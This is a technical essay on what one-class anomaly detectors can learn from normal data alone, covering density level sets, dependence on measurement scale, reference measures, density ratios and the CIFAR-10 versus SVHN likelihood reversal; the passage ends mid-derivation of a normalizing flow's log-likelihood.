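# What Counts as an Anomaly When a Detector Is Trained Only on Normal Data

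## Learning from normal examples alone

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations out of line with the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment, a crack in a machine part or diseased tissue on a microscope slide. Statisticians wrote the first formal definitions of what they called "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century. Software that does the same job now watches card payments, logins and company networks, mostly unnoticed. In the usual arrangement a program receives a collection of examples that somebody takes to be normal, builds a model of them, and afterwards raises an alarm at any new input that departs too far from the model. A program that learns this way is a one-class learner, and the examples are its normal data. ("Normal" means acceptable here. The bell-shaped curve that statisticians also call normal goes by its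 other name, Gaussian.)

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of every class it has to tell apart, but anomalies are usually unavailable for training. They are rare, and some are expensive to collect. Recording the sound of a failing turbine, for example, could mean wrecking one. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) add in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that anomalies do not form a class. After installation, a system may meet a kind of abnormality that no one had seen before, and a classifier trained on known faults can easily miss it. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that training on the few anomalies people do collect leaves fewer for testing the detector.

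Suppose the owner of a website for cat photographs trains a one-class learner on ten thousand of them to catch uploads that do not belong. Four new pictures arrive, showing a dog, a cat obscured by grain from a failing image sensor, a cat seen from below on a glass table, and a cat seen through a scratched lens. All four differ from anything in the training data, but the owner probably wants an alarm only for the dog. A camera repair shop might train the same software on the same photographs and want alarms for the grain and the scratch, but not for the dog. The training photographs alone therefore cannot determine which differences the software should flag.

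### Anomalies as regions of low density

The standard definition does not mention purposes. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from the informal idea of an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality" and turn it into probability theory. They assume a law of normal behaviour, a probability distribution from which all normal inputs come, with a density $p^+(x)$. The density at a point $x$ is the probability per unit of length, area or volume around it, so it is high where normal inputs crowd together and low where they are sparse. The anomalies are the set

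$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold small enough that normal inputs seldom land in $\mathcal{A}$. Everything above the threshold forms the density level set, the region that the detector accepts.

Normal data occasionally includes unlikely examples. Ruff and colleagues mention the LaPerm, a rare breed of cat. Strictly speaking, a LaPerm among cat photographs is an outlier, an unlikely draw from the distribution of normal data, while a dog is an anomaly, a draw from a different distribution. Because the same methods detect both, Ruff and colleagues use one word for the two, and the definition puts the LaPerm and the dog in the same set. In practice, $p^+$ is also unknown, so the learner has to estimate it from the examples, which may already include a few dogs.

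People usually choose $\tau$ so that the accepted region holds a set share of the normal data, say 95%, but infinitely many regions can hold that share. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) illustrates this with several regions that each contain 95% of the probability under the standard Gaussian, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives three such regions, with the arithmetic for three imaginary populations of anomalies.

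| Values accepted as normal | Normal inputs flagged | Missed if anomalies spread evenly from −10 to 10 | Missed if all anomalies equal 0 | Missed if all anomalies equal −1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1.96 and 1.96 | 5% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Above −1.645 | 5% | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Everything except −0.063 to 0.063 | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |

The rule in the last row rejects the most typical values, which seems perverse, but it is the only one of the three that would flag a broken gauge stuck at zero. All three rules raise equally many false alarms on normal inputs, so we can't tell from normal data which is better. The threshold determines how many normal inputs are flagged, but not which abnormal ones are.

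The density level set is the cut in the top row, and what singles it out is size: of all the regions that hold 95% of the probability, it is the smallest. If anomalies fall evenly over the whole space, the share that a detector misses is just the share of the space that it accepts, so the smallest region misses fewest. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods make this assumption without stating it. There is something to be said for it. A person who knows nothing about the coming anomalies has no reason to expect them in one place more than another. It is still an assumption about anomalies, though, and it concerns exactly the thing that the training data leave out. ("Smallest" also depends on the scale of measurement, and a stretched scale can pick out a different region.)

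The same hole shows up in the training objective. Ruff and colleagues write the task as an ordinary classification problem with two costs to keep low:

$$\text{risk}(f) = \mathbb{E}^{+}\big[\ell_{\text{alarm}}(f(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}^{-}\big[\ell_{\text{miss}}(f(x))\big].$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $\ell_{\text{alarm}}$ is the penalty for flagging a normal input, and $\ell_{\text{miss}}$ is the penalty for letting an anomaly through. $\mathbb{E}^{+}$ is the average over normal inputs and $\mathbb{E}^{-}$ is the average over anomalies. Ten thousand cat photographs are enough to estimate the left-hand term, which measures false alarms, but there are no data for the right-hand term, which measures missed anomalies. A detector that accepts every picture minimises the left-hand term, so something else has to limit what the detector accepts. One classic method draws a ball around the normal data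 and penalises its radius. Ruff and colleagues derive that penalty from the two-term formula by assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the space.

Without such an assumption, even a cleverer method can, in theory, do nothing. Le Lan and Dinh report a proof by other researchers that no test can separate a known distribution from an unspecified distribution of outliers better than guessing. They conclude that anyone who builds a density-based detector should state the prior knowledge that goes into it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead emphasizes the definition of normal. In its example, a detector of things that are not hot dogs, the builder decides beforehand that hot dogs are the normal class and that French and American ones both count. That is sensible advice, but the one-class learner isn't given this decision. It gets only pictures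 of hot dogs, and if they were all taken in daylight or on white plates, they fit "hot dogs in daylight" or "food on a white plate" just as well.

### Four photographs and the words for them

Researchers sort deviations by the level at which they occur. A sensory anomaly deviates in low-level features such as texture, noise or edges. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a cut in a carpet's weave, and the grainy cat and the scratched-lens cat are also sensory anomalies. A semantic anomaly deviates in high-level content, and their example is a dog among cats.

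The cat on the glass table is harder to place because definitions of a semantic anomaly differ. Ruff and colleagues count any deviation in "high-level factors of variation" as semantic, and they list an object's orientation among those factors, which would make the view from below a semantic anomaly. Hojjati and colleagues require a semantic anomaly to belong to a different class, so a cat seen from below, which is still a cat, does not qualify. Yang and colleagues call an anomaly sensory when the look of the images changes but their classes do not, so by their definition the photograph is a sensory anomaly.

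Two other terms, nuisance variation and defect, depend on what the user wants. Nuisance variation is a deviation the user wants the detector to ignore, typically a change in lighting, background or camera angle. A defect is a flaw in the inspected object that the user wants it to find. The scratch on the lens is a sensory anomaly for everybody, and it is also nuisance variation for the owner of the website and a defect for the repair shop. The picture alone cannot determine which label applies, because that depends on the user.

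What counts as an anomaly can change from hour to hour, even for the same user. Wilkinghoff and colleagues give the example of a camera in a museum gallery. At night, a member of staff walking through is on patrol, but a stranger is an intruder. A visitor kneeling during opening hours is normal, but a member of staff kneeling is suspicious. They argue that normal data pool many contexts into one distribution, which can be divided into contexts in more than one way. Without information about the context, they say, the data cannot show whether a variation is a change of context or a real abnormality. They propose judging each input given its context, which a clock or staff list could help supply. Theirs is a position paper, supported by argument and examples. They also acknowledge that a model left to infer contexts for itself may find divisions that fit the statistics but mean nothing to a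 person.

### Scores, distances and representations

Most detectors compute an anomaly score, a number that should be higher the stranger the input. A method that estimates density can use $-\log p(x)$, which rises as the density falls. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the alarms are used. A bank whose analysts can look into a hundred alarms a day will set it so that about a hundred payments exceed it. A card company that blocks the card automatically will set it higher, because each false alarm blocks a legitimate customer's card.

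It is easiest to see where a score comes from in nearest-neighbour scoring, which needs no training phase in the ordinary sense. The program stores the ten thousand cat photographs as lists of numbers, compares a new picture with every one of them, and reports the distance to the closest. If the numbers are pixel brightness values, the distance adds up the differences pixel by pixel. Ruff and colleagues give an example of a white cat that is closer to a dog than to the other cats by this measure. Such a dog would get a low score and pass as normal. The cat on the glass table could well get a high score, because it has light and dark patches where the other photographs do not.

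The program could instead turn each picture into a different list of numbers before it measures anything, one that records whiskers, slit pupils and the shape of the snout. Such a list is called a representation, and its entries are called features. The dog is now far from every cat, and sensor grain may hardly affect the distances. The photographs and the scoring rule are the same, but different pictures trigger alarms. Ruff and colleagues consider it inherently difficult to find such features without labels. The ten thousand photographs don't show which list to choose, because in both lists all the cats are close enough to other cats to set a threshold.

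Good features do not remove the problem either. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, cut photographs of factory products into small patches and turned these into features with a large pretrained image network. They artificially altered the lighting and background of normal images and kept the 32 directions, out of 768, along which the features moved most. Then they measured how each real test patch differed from its nearest normal patch. About 48% of the difference (by squared length) lay along those 32 directions for patches with a defect, and 44% for patches without one. For randomly chosen directions it would be about 4%. Defects and changes in lighting therefore move the features in largely the same way, and neither the size nor the direction of the difference shows which has occurred.

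### What a good test result means

A detector's quality is usually summarized by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. If cats are normal and dogs are anomalies, a test set with a hundred photographs of each gives 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the dog scores higher. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A result far below 50% means that the detector ranks the anomalies as *more* normal than the normal inputs. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show what share of alarms will be false in use. If one upload in a thousand is a dog, a detector that catches every dog and flags 5% of the cats will raise about fifty false alarms for each true one.

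Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors trained on the same images of handwritten digits. They tested the detectors on MNIST-C, an existing benchmark that contains such digits with fifteen kinds of damage, and used the AUROC to measure how well each detector separated damaged digits from intact ones for each kind of damage. These are the results for four of the detectors on six kinds of damage, in per cent.

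| Damage to the digits | Gaussian | Kernel density estimate | Deep one-class classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Brightness | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.7 | 100.0 |
| Fog | 100.0 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| Motion blur | 38.1 | 8.1 | 70.7 | 95.1 |
| Change of scale | 7.5 | 5.0 | 79.8 | 40.4 |
| Shift within the frame | 94.5 | 76.2 | 98.8 | 92.2 |

The Gaussian detector fits a single bell-shaped cloud to the pixel values, and the kernel density estimate puts a small bump of probability on every training image and adds the bumps up. The deep one-class classifier is a neural network that learns to map normal images close to one point and scores a new image by its distance from there. The autoencoder compresses an image, rebuilds it, and uses the error as the score. On stripes, the four detectors' results were indistinguishable. On fog, the Gaussian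 is perfect and the deep classifier is far worse than guessing, while on rescaled digits the reverse is true. All four were trained on the same normal data, so these differences come from the methods. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this general problem underspecification, meaning that many different models satisfy the training objective and its test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a related term, the shortcut, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

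How the detectors in the table rank depends on what the user counts as an anomaly. The deep classifier's 98.8% AUROC on shifted digits is a success for a user who wants to know when a digit is out of place. A post office that reads handwritten codes on envelopes would want a 7 to count as a 7 wherever it sits in the frame, so for that user the same 98.8% is a measure of false alarms. Computing the AUROC requires a test set already sorted into normal and anomalous inputs, so whoever labels the test set decides what counts as an anomaly, which the training data left open.

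## One distribution measured on two scales

A detector of unusual photographs can go wrong because it estimated the density badly or saw too few examples. Neither problem can occur with a single measured quantity whose distribution is known, but we still have to choose which values to flag.

Suppose a factory checks the acidity of its waste water by measuring the concentration of hydrogen ions, which it records as a multiple of the median. A reading of 6 means six times the median concentration, and 0.1 means a tenth of it. The engineers know for certain that on normal days the natural logarithm of the reading follows the standard Gaussian. Chemists usually quote acidity as pH, which is itself a logarithm of the concentration, so the engineers could reasonably build a detector on either the raw or the logarithmic scale. They build both, and each detector accepts the densest region on its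 scale that holds 95% of normal readings.

### Deriving the two regions

On the logarithmic scale, a reading $x$ becomes $y = \ln x$. The density of $y$ is highest at 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so the densest 95% of the distribution lies between −1.96 and 1.96. In the original units, this range is $e^{-1.96}$ to $e^{1.96}$, or 0.141 to 7.10.

On the ordinary scale the density of the same readings is

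$$p(x) = \frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(\ln x)^2/2}.$$

Its logarithm is $-\tfrac12(\ln x)^2 - \ln x$, or equivalently $-\tfrac12(\ln x + 1)^2$, up to a constant. The density therefore depends only on how far $\ln x$ is from −1 and falls as that distance grows, so the densest region has the form $|\ln x + 1| \le c$. To hold 95% of the probability, $c$ must satisfy $\Phi(c-1) - \Phi(-c-1) = 0.95$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian value falls below $z$. The numerical solution is $c \approx 2.646$, and the region runs from $e^{-3.646}$ to $e^{1.646}$, or 0.026 to 5.19.

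| | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Densest reading | 0.37 | 1 |
| Readings accepted | 0.026 to 5.19 | 0.141 to 7.10 |
| Lowest density accepted | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Density at 0.1 | 0.282 (accepted) | 0.028 (flagged) |
| Density at 6 | 0.013 (flagged) | 0.080 (accepted) |
| False alarms on low readings | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| False alarms on high readings | 4.99% | 2.5% |

The two detectors use the same distribution and raise false alarms equally often, yet they classify both 0.1 and 6 differently. On the ordinary scale, the density at 0.1 is about 21 times the density at 6, but on the logarithmic scale, the density at 6 is nearly three times the density at 0.1. More data cannot resolve the difference, because the engineers already know the distribution exactly.

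### Why the density moves

A density is a probability divided by a length, and changing the scale changes only the length. Readings between 0.09 and 0.11 make up about 0.56% of normal readings on either scale. The logarithmic scale lengthens this interval from 0.02 to 0.2, so the density there falls to a tenth. Around 6, the logarithmic scale shortens intervals instead, and the density rises sixfold.

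The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If $y = f(x)$ and $f$ is smooth and reversible, then

$$p_Y(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

For the logarithm, $f'(x) = 1/x$, so the new density is $x$ times the old one. At $x = 0.1$ this gives 0.1 × 0.282 = 0.028, as in the table. With several variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces $|f'(x)|$. It is the factor by which $f$ scales a small volume around $x$.

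Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change of units multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the ranking of inputs by density. The engineers can therefore switch from the natural logarithm of concentration to pH without changing any alarms. Only a nonlinear change of scale, such as from concentration to pH, can reorder the readings.

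Le Lan and Dinh consider this a failing of density-based detection. They propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether a detector flags an input should not change under any continuous, reversible transformation of the inputs. They argue from classification. Suppose a chemist labels a great many bottles of water as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on the labels will sort the bottles the same way on either scale, because the labels don't depend on the scale. Whether a bottle is anomalous should likewise depend only on the water. The principle matters in practice because image models had rated pictures from other datasets as likelier than pictures like those they were trained on, and researchers had mostly blamed faulty density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect estimate would not have guaranteed success.

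They then show how much a change of scale can do. One rewriting replaces each reading by the share of normal readings below it, which turns 0.1 into 0.011 and 6 into 0.963. Normal readings are spread perfectly evenly on this new scale from 0 to 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and no point stands out. The same trick works for many variables. The first variable becomes its percentile, the second becomes its percentile among inputs that share the first, and so on. (The construction needs a density that is positive throughout a region without holes or dents.)

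Another rewriting gives every point whatever density one likes. Choose any continuous positive function $s(x)$ that stays above some fixed positive number, and define the new scale by

$$z(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of this scale is $p/s$, so by the change-of-variables formula the new density is $p$ divided by $p/s$, which is $s$. With several variables, changing the scale of one of them is enough.

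This is enough to turn the perverse rule from the previous section into a density level set rule. The perverse rule rejects only the values between −0.063 and 0.063, which for the factory are readings between about 0.94 and 1.06. If $s$ is 0.1 for those readings and 1 for all others (with the joins smoothed a little), they take up a length of 0.5 on the new scale, while the remaining 95% take up 0.95. The rejected readings therefore have the lowest density. Nobody would choose such a scale, but the engineers would have to reject it because of what they know about water.

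### Typicality

One attempted repair changes what the detector does with the density. In high dimensions the densest point of a distribution can be a very unusual place to find anything. A draw from a standard Gaussian with 1,000 variables nearly always lies about 32 units from the centre (the square root of 1,000), although the density is highest at the centre itself. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed a typicality test, which accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the *average* log-density and flags those that are too dense as well as those that are too sparse. For a group of $N$ inputs the condition is

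$$\left| H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over normal data and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

The test deals with the empty centre, but its result still depends on the scale because it takes $p$ as its input. On the percentile scale, $\log p$ is 0 everywhere and $H$ is also 0, so every input or group of inputs passes, as Le Lan and Dinh note. In the factory, if the engineers set $\epsilon$ to accept 95% of single readings, the test accepts the same ranges as before, 0.026 to 5.19 on the ordinary scale and 0.141 to 7.10 on the logarithmic one. The ranges don't change because, with one variable, the log density of the densest reading is never far enough above the average for the test to reject it.

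### The yardstick as a guess about anomalies

In most detectors, the length in "probability divided by length" is an unstated choice. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) includes it in the definition of an anomaly. The paper defines the density $h$ of the distribution of normal data relative to a reference measure $\mu$, which assigns a size to every region, so that the probability of a region is the integral of $h$ over it with respect to $\mu$. Inputs with $h(x) \le \rho$ are anomalous, so $\mu$ and the threshold $\rho$ together determine the anomalies. Algorithms that tacitly assume evenly spread anomalies use a uniform $\mu$, so the user chooses only $\rho$.

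Their main result turns the yardstick into something more tangible. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution from which a program can draw artificial inputs. Mix normal inputs and artificial ones, with a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ of normal ones, and ask for the chance that a given input is normal. By Bayes' rule it is

$$P(\text{normal} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$. Finding the density level set is therefore the same task as training an ordinary classifier to tell normal data from samples of $\mu$. This result justifies the old practice of generating artificial anomalies when real ones are unavailable. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) conclude in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* that the reference measure is a prior on anomalies, meaning an assumption about where they will fall, made before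 seeing any.

The factory's two detectors would train on different artificial anomalies. Suppose these cover readings from 0.01 to 20. On the ordinary scale, they are spread evenly over concentration, so about 0.5% of them lie below 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, they are spread evenly over the logarithm of concentration, so about 30% lie below 0.1. The table shows the share of artificial anomalies that each detector would miss.

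| Readings accepted | Missed if anomalies are even in concentration | Missed if anomalies are even in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 to 5.19 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.141 to 7.10 | 35% | 52% |

Each detector does better on its own scale. Steinwart and colleagues also propose comparing detectors by their error rate in the artificial classification task when no real anomalies are available. But that comparison is only as good as the choice of $\mu$, and here changing $\mu$ reverses it.

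The uniform prior puts half a percent of anomalies below 0.1 on one scale and nearly a third on the other, so it is hard to accept Davenport and colleagues' description of it as noninformative. Their experiments do support it as a practical default. They took five small two-class datasets, trained on one class, and treated the other as the anomalies. In some cases the detector did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the real anomalies, and they conclude that the uniform assumption is often quite robust. Those datasets had between 2 and 20 variables. They warn that with more variables, most uniformly drawn points fall so far from the data that they are useless for training.

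### The one-class support vector machine

Some methods are defined without a density or a yardstick. The best known is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 2001. Like a kernel density estimate, it adds up bumps (kernels) centred on training examples, but it learns a weight for each. The sum is a function $f$, and inputs where $f$ is low are anomalies. Training balances two penalties, one on normal examples where $f$ is too low and the other, a regulariser, on functions that are large or wiggly.

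Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, worked out what this procedure converges to when the kernel is a Gaussian bump. As examples accumulate and the bumps narrow at a suitable rate, the regulariser approaches the integral of $f(x)^2$, and the machine in effect minimises

$$\int \Big[\, p(x)\,\max(0,\, 1 - f(x)) + \lambda f(x)^2 \Big]\, dx,$$

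where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum can be found separately at each $x$. While $f$ is below 1, the derivative of the bracket is $-p(x) + 2\lambda f(x)$, which is zero when $f(x) = p(x)/2\lambda$. Above that the first cost vanishes and there is no gain from raising $f$ further. So the one-class SVM ends up with the density, cut off at $2\lambda$.

Because of the $dx$, the penalty weights every unit of length equally on whatever scale the kernel uses to compare inputs. Readings of 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 apart in concentration and 0.69 apart in logarithms, while 6 and 7 are 1 apart in concentration and 0.15 apart in logarithms. Given the same readings on the two scales, the machine would converge to two different densities and so to the factory's two detectors. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, trace this to the regulariser,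 which both limits the function's complexity and stands in for the loss from accepting background inputs. A single setting governs both roles, so they are hard to adjust separately.

With a finite dataset, the width of the bumps also matters. Among the settings that accept the desired share of normal data, Davenport and colleagues pick the one that accepts the fewest points drawn from $\mu$, which makes the uniform reference explicit again.

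### Ratios of densities

If the engineers can say where anomalies fall, they can compare two densities instead of thresholding one. Let $q$ be the density of anomalies and $p$ that of normal inputs. A change of scale divides both by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{q_Y(f(x))}{p_Y(f(x))} = \frac{q_X(x)\,/\,|f'(x)|}{p_X(x)\,/\,|f'(x)|} = \frac{q_X(x)}{p_X(x)}.$$

Suppose a faulty dosing pump adds too much alkali, so that the logarithm of the reading is Gaussian around −2 instead of 0. At a reading of 0.1, the densities with and without the fault are 3.81 and 0.282 on the ordinary scale, and 0.381 and 0.028 on the logarithmic scale. On both scales, the density with the fault is about 13.5 times the density without it. At a reading of 6, the ratio is about 0.004 on both scales. An engineer looking for this fault therefore flags 0.1 and ignores 6, whichever scale the instrument uses.

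Kasieczka and colleagues tested the difference with trained detectors. Their normal data followed a standard Gaussian in two variables, and their anomalies followed the same Gaussian shifted by 1 in each. They trained an autoencoder and a normalizing flow (a neural network that learns a reversible map to a simple distribution and computes the density with the change-of-variables formula) on normal data alone. They also trained a classifier to separate normal data from a mixture in which 10% were anomalies. All three worked on the original scale. After a percentile transformation, the autoencoder and the flow could not find the anomalies, and after another, deliberately awkward curved transformation, they ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal data. The classifier, which learns a ratio, performed the same on all three scales. Kasieczka and colleagues call these transformations contrived.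 The effect was smaller but not negligible on simulated particle collisions described by quantities that physicists actually use. They add that the cancellation is exact only in theory, and that a classifier may still learn better from well-chosen inputs in practice.

The ratio does not depend on the scale because it uses additional information, the density $q$. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ordinary density score is already a ratio, with a uniform density as $q$, and that any other choice of $q$ is also a guess about anomalies, but an explicit one. *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026), which requires regions of highest density for moving systems, makes the same distinction in geometric terms. Nothing changes if the reference measure is transformed along with the data, but a different physical reference measure can reorder the densities.

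### Are some coordinates natural?

A chemist may object that nobody measures water on a scale built to make the median reading look anomalous. Chemists settled on pH, and the logarithms of the readings form a bell curve. On this view, treating every reversible scale as equally good discards what chemists know.

The objection is partly right. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), on the related problem of judging statistical inferences, treats it as reasonable for a penalty to depend on the scale when a quantity has physical meaning or a preferred scale. When the coordinates are mere bookkeeping, such a penalty can "smuggle in preferences" that the problem does not determine. If the concern is damage to a river, and damage grows linearly with pH, then pH is the right scale for that concern.

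But the scale would have to be natural for the anomalies, and the bell curve describes only the normal data. It gives no reason to think that faults are spread evenly over logarithms. Acidity also has two natural scales. The amount of alkali needed to neutralise the water is proportional to the concentration, so the engineer who buys the alkali has as good a reason to use the ordinary scale as the chemist has to use pH, and the two would get different alarms.

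For more complicated inputs, there is often little reason to treat the default scale as natural. Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to reproduce a "Shirley card", a reference portrait used for calibrating colour, and that pictures are processed further before anyone trains on them. They also construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades close to black. A person would call the white pixels the anomalies. In ordinary red, green and blue values, though, the near-black shades are spread over a thousand times the volume, so the two groups have the same density, and a density detector flags only pixels of a particular dark grey. In physics, *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) lists dependence on coordinates as an inherent limitation of outlier detection and urges care in choosing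 the representation, since a signal outside the low-density regions of that representation will be missed.

A one-class learner can hardly obey the invariance principle, except with a single variable, where it can flag the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of readings. The verdicts then stay the same under every continuous, reversible change of scale, because such a change either preserves or reverses the order of the readings. This rule happens to coincide with the logarithmic detector. It still assumes that anomalies are extreme, so it would never flag a gauge stuck at 1.

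With two or more variables, even this does not work. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible rewriting can exchange the densities of any two inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first spreads the data evenly over a cube, then rotates a disc that contains both points. The rotation is a half turn at the points' distance from the centre and fades to nothing at the disc's edge, so the points change places and the data stay evenly spread. Finally, the proof undoes the spreading. A detector that has access only to the normal distribution must flag the same region after the swap, because the distribution is the same. If it obeys the principle, it must also give each of the two moved inputs its old verdict. Both can hold only if the two inputs had the same verdict to begin with. Since they could be any two inputs, the detector must flag everything or nothing.

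Any one-class detector of several variables that flags some inputs and accepts others uses information besides the distribution of normal data. So the principle is better read as a diagnosis of such detectors than as a standard that a better algorithm could meet. The chemist's reply amounts to saying that the extra information can come from natural coordinates. It can also come from the choice of bins. Counting readings in bins avoids densities, but somebody has to decide whether the bins have equal widths in concentration or in pH.

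### Using unlabelled data instead of an assumption

The missing information can also come from a different kind of data. Smola, Song and Teo (2009), in *Relative Novelty Detection*, let the user supply the reference measure as a sample from another distribution. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, propose using a batch of unchecked inputs that probably contains some anomalies, which many users already have. The factory might have a year of readings that inspectors have certified as normal and a month of readings that nobody has checked.

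Call the density of normal readings $h_0$, that of anomalies $h_1$, and the unknown share of anomalies in the unchecked batch $\pi$. The density of the batch is $h_X = (1-\pi)h_0 + \pi h_1$. Dividing by $h_0$ gives

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

The right-hand side rises whenever $h_1/h_0$ rises, so the two ratios rank inputs identically. In the limit of enough data, a classifier trained to tell certified readings from unchecked ones is therefore the best detector of the anomalies in the batch, even without any labelled anomalies. The user doesn't need to know $\pi$ or $h_1$. If a tenth of the unchecked readings come from the faulty pump, readings near 0.1 are about 2.25 times as common in the unchecked batch as in the certified year, and readings near 6 are slightly rarer. The classifier picks up this difference on either scale. The method also finds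 anomalies where normal data are dense, since enough anomalies there make readings more common than in the certified data.

Scott and Blanchard compared this use of unlabelled data with a detector that assumes uniform anomalies, using kernel density estimates for both. On a dataset where the two classes are well separated, the AUROC was 93% with unlabelled data and 92% without. On the splice dataset, where the anomalies overlap heavily with the normal class, it was 95% against 42%, so the detector that assumed uniform anomalies did worse than guessing. This contrasts with the robustness that Davenport and colleagues had found. In both datasets, though, half of the unlabelled inputs were anomalies, a proportion few factories would see. On a third dataset, where 10% were anomalies, the AUROC was 89% with unlabelled data and 82% without.

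The method's most obvious requirement is that $\pi$ be above zero. If the unchecked batch holds no anomalies, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions, and its results can be arbitrarily bad. As a safeguard, Scott and Blanchard add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial points to the batch. Any real anomalies outweigh the artificial ones, but otherwise the method falls back on the density level set and its reference measure.

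Rare anomalies are nearly as troublesome. The bound on the detector's error contains a factor $1/\pi$, so when one reading in a thousand is anomalous, it allows small classification errors to grow a thousandfold. If the pump fault occurred at that rate, readings near 0.1 would be only about 1.3% more common than usual. A batch of a thousand readings normally has about six between 0.09 and 0.11, so the excess would be too small to see.

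The normal readings in the batch must also follow the same distribution as the certified ones. If the factory changed its detergent between the two batches and the water became harmlessly more alkaline, the classifier would learn to flag the new detergent as readily as the broken pump. It picks up whatever differs between the batches, so the engineers still have to decide which differences matter.

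## Photographs, house numbers and image density models

The factory's engineers had one reading at a time and knew its distribution. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and nobody knows their distribution, so a model has to be trained to estimate the density. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system could estimate the density of its inputs and distrust those with a low density. Applying this to images required better models. By 2018 neural networks could learn a collection of photographs well enough to generate new ones, and several groups tried them as anomaly detectors.

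Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then measured the model's density for each image, called its likelihood, on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

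| Glow trained on | Measured on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unseen photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN house numbers, unseen | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, unseen | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Glow assigned the house numbers a log-likelihood about one bit per value higher than the photographs it had trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the likelihood of an average house number was about $2^{3300}$ times that of an average unseen photograph. Groups that repeated the experiment got AUROCs between 8% and 10%.

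The reversal also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in variational autoencoders, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet itself. Averaging five Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

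When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. A later repeat of the experiment measured an AUROC of 98.3%. The same two datasets therefore yield a nearly perfect detector or one far worse than guessing, depending on which is treated as normal.

### Variance, compressed size and typical sets

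Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's arithmetic. A flow turns an image $x$ into an output $f(x)$ that should resemble a draw from a Gaussian, and the log-likelihood has two terms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

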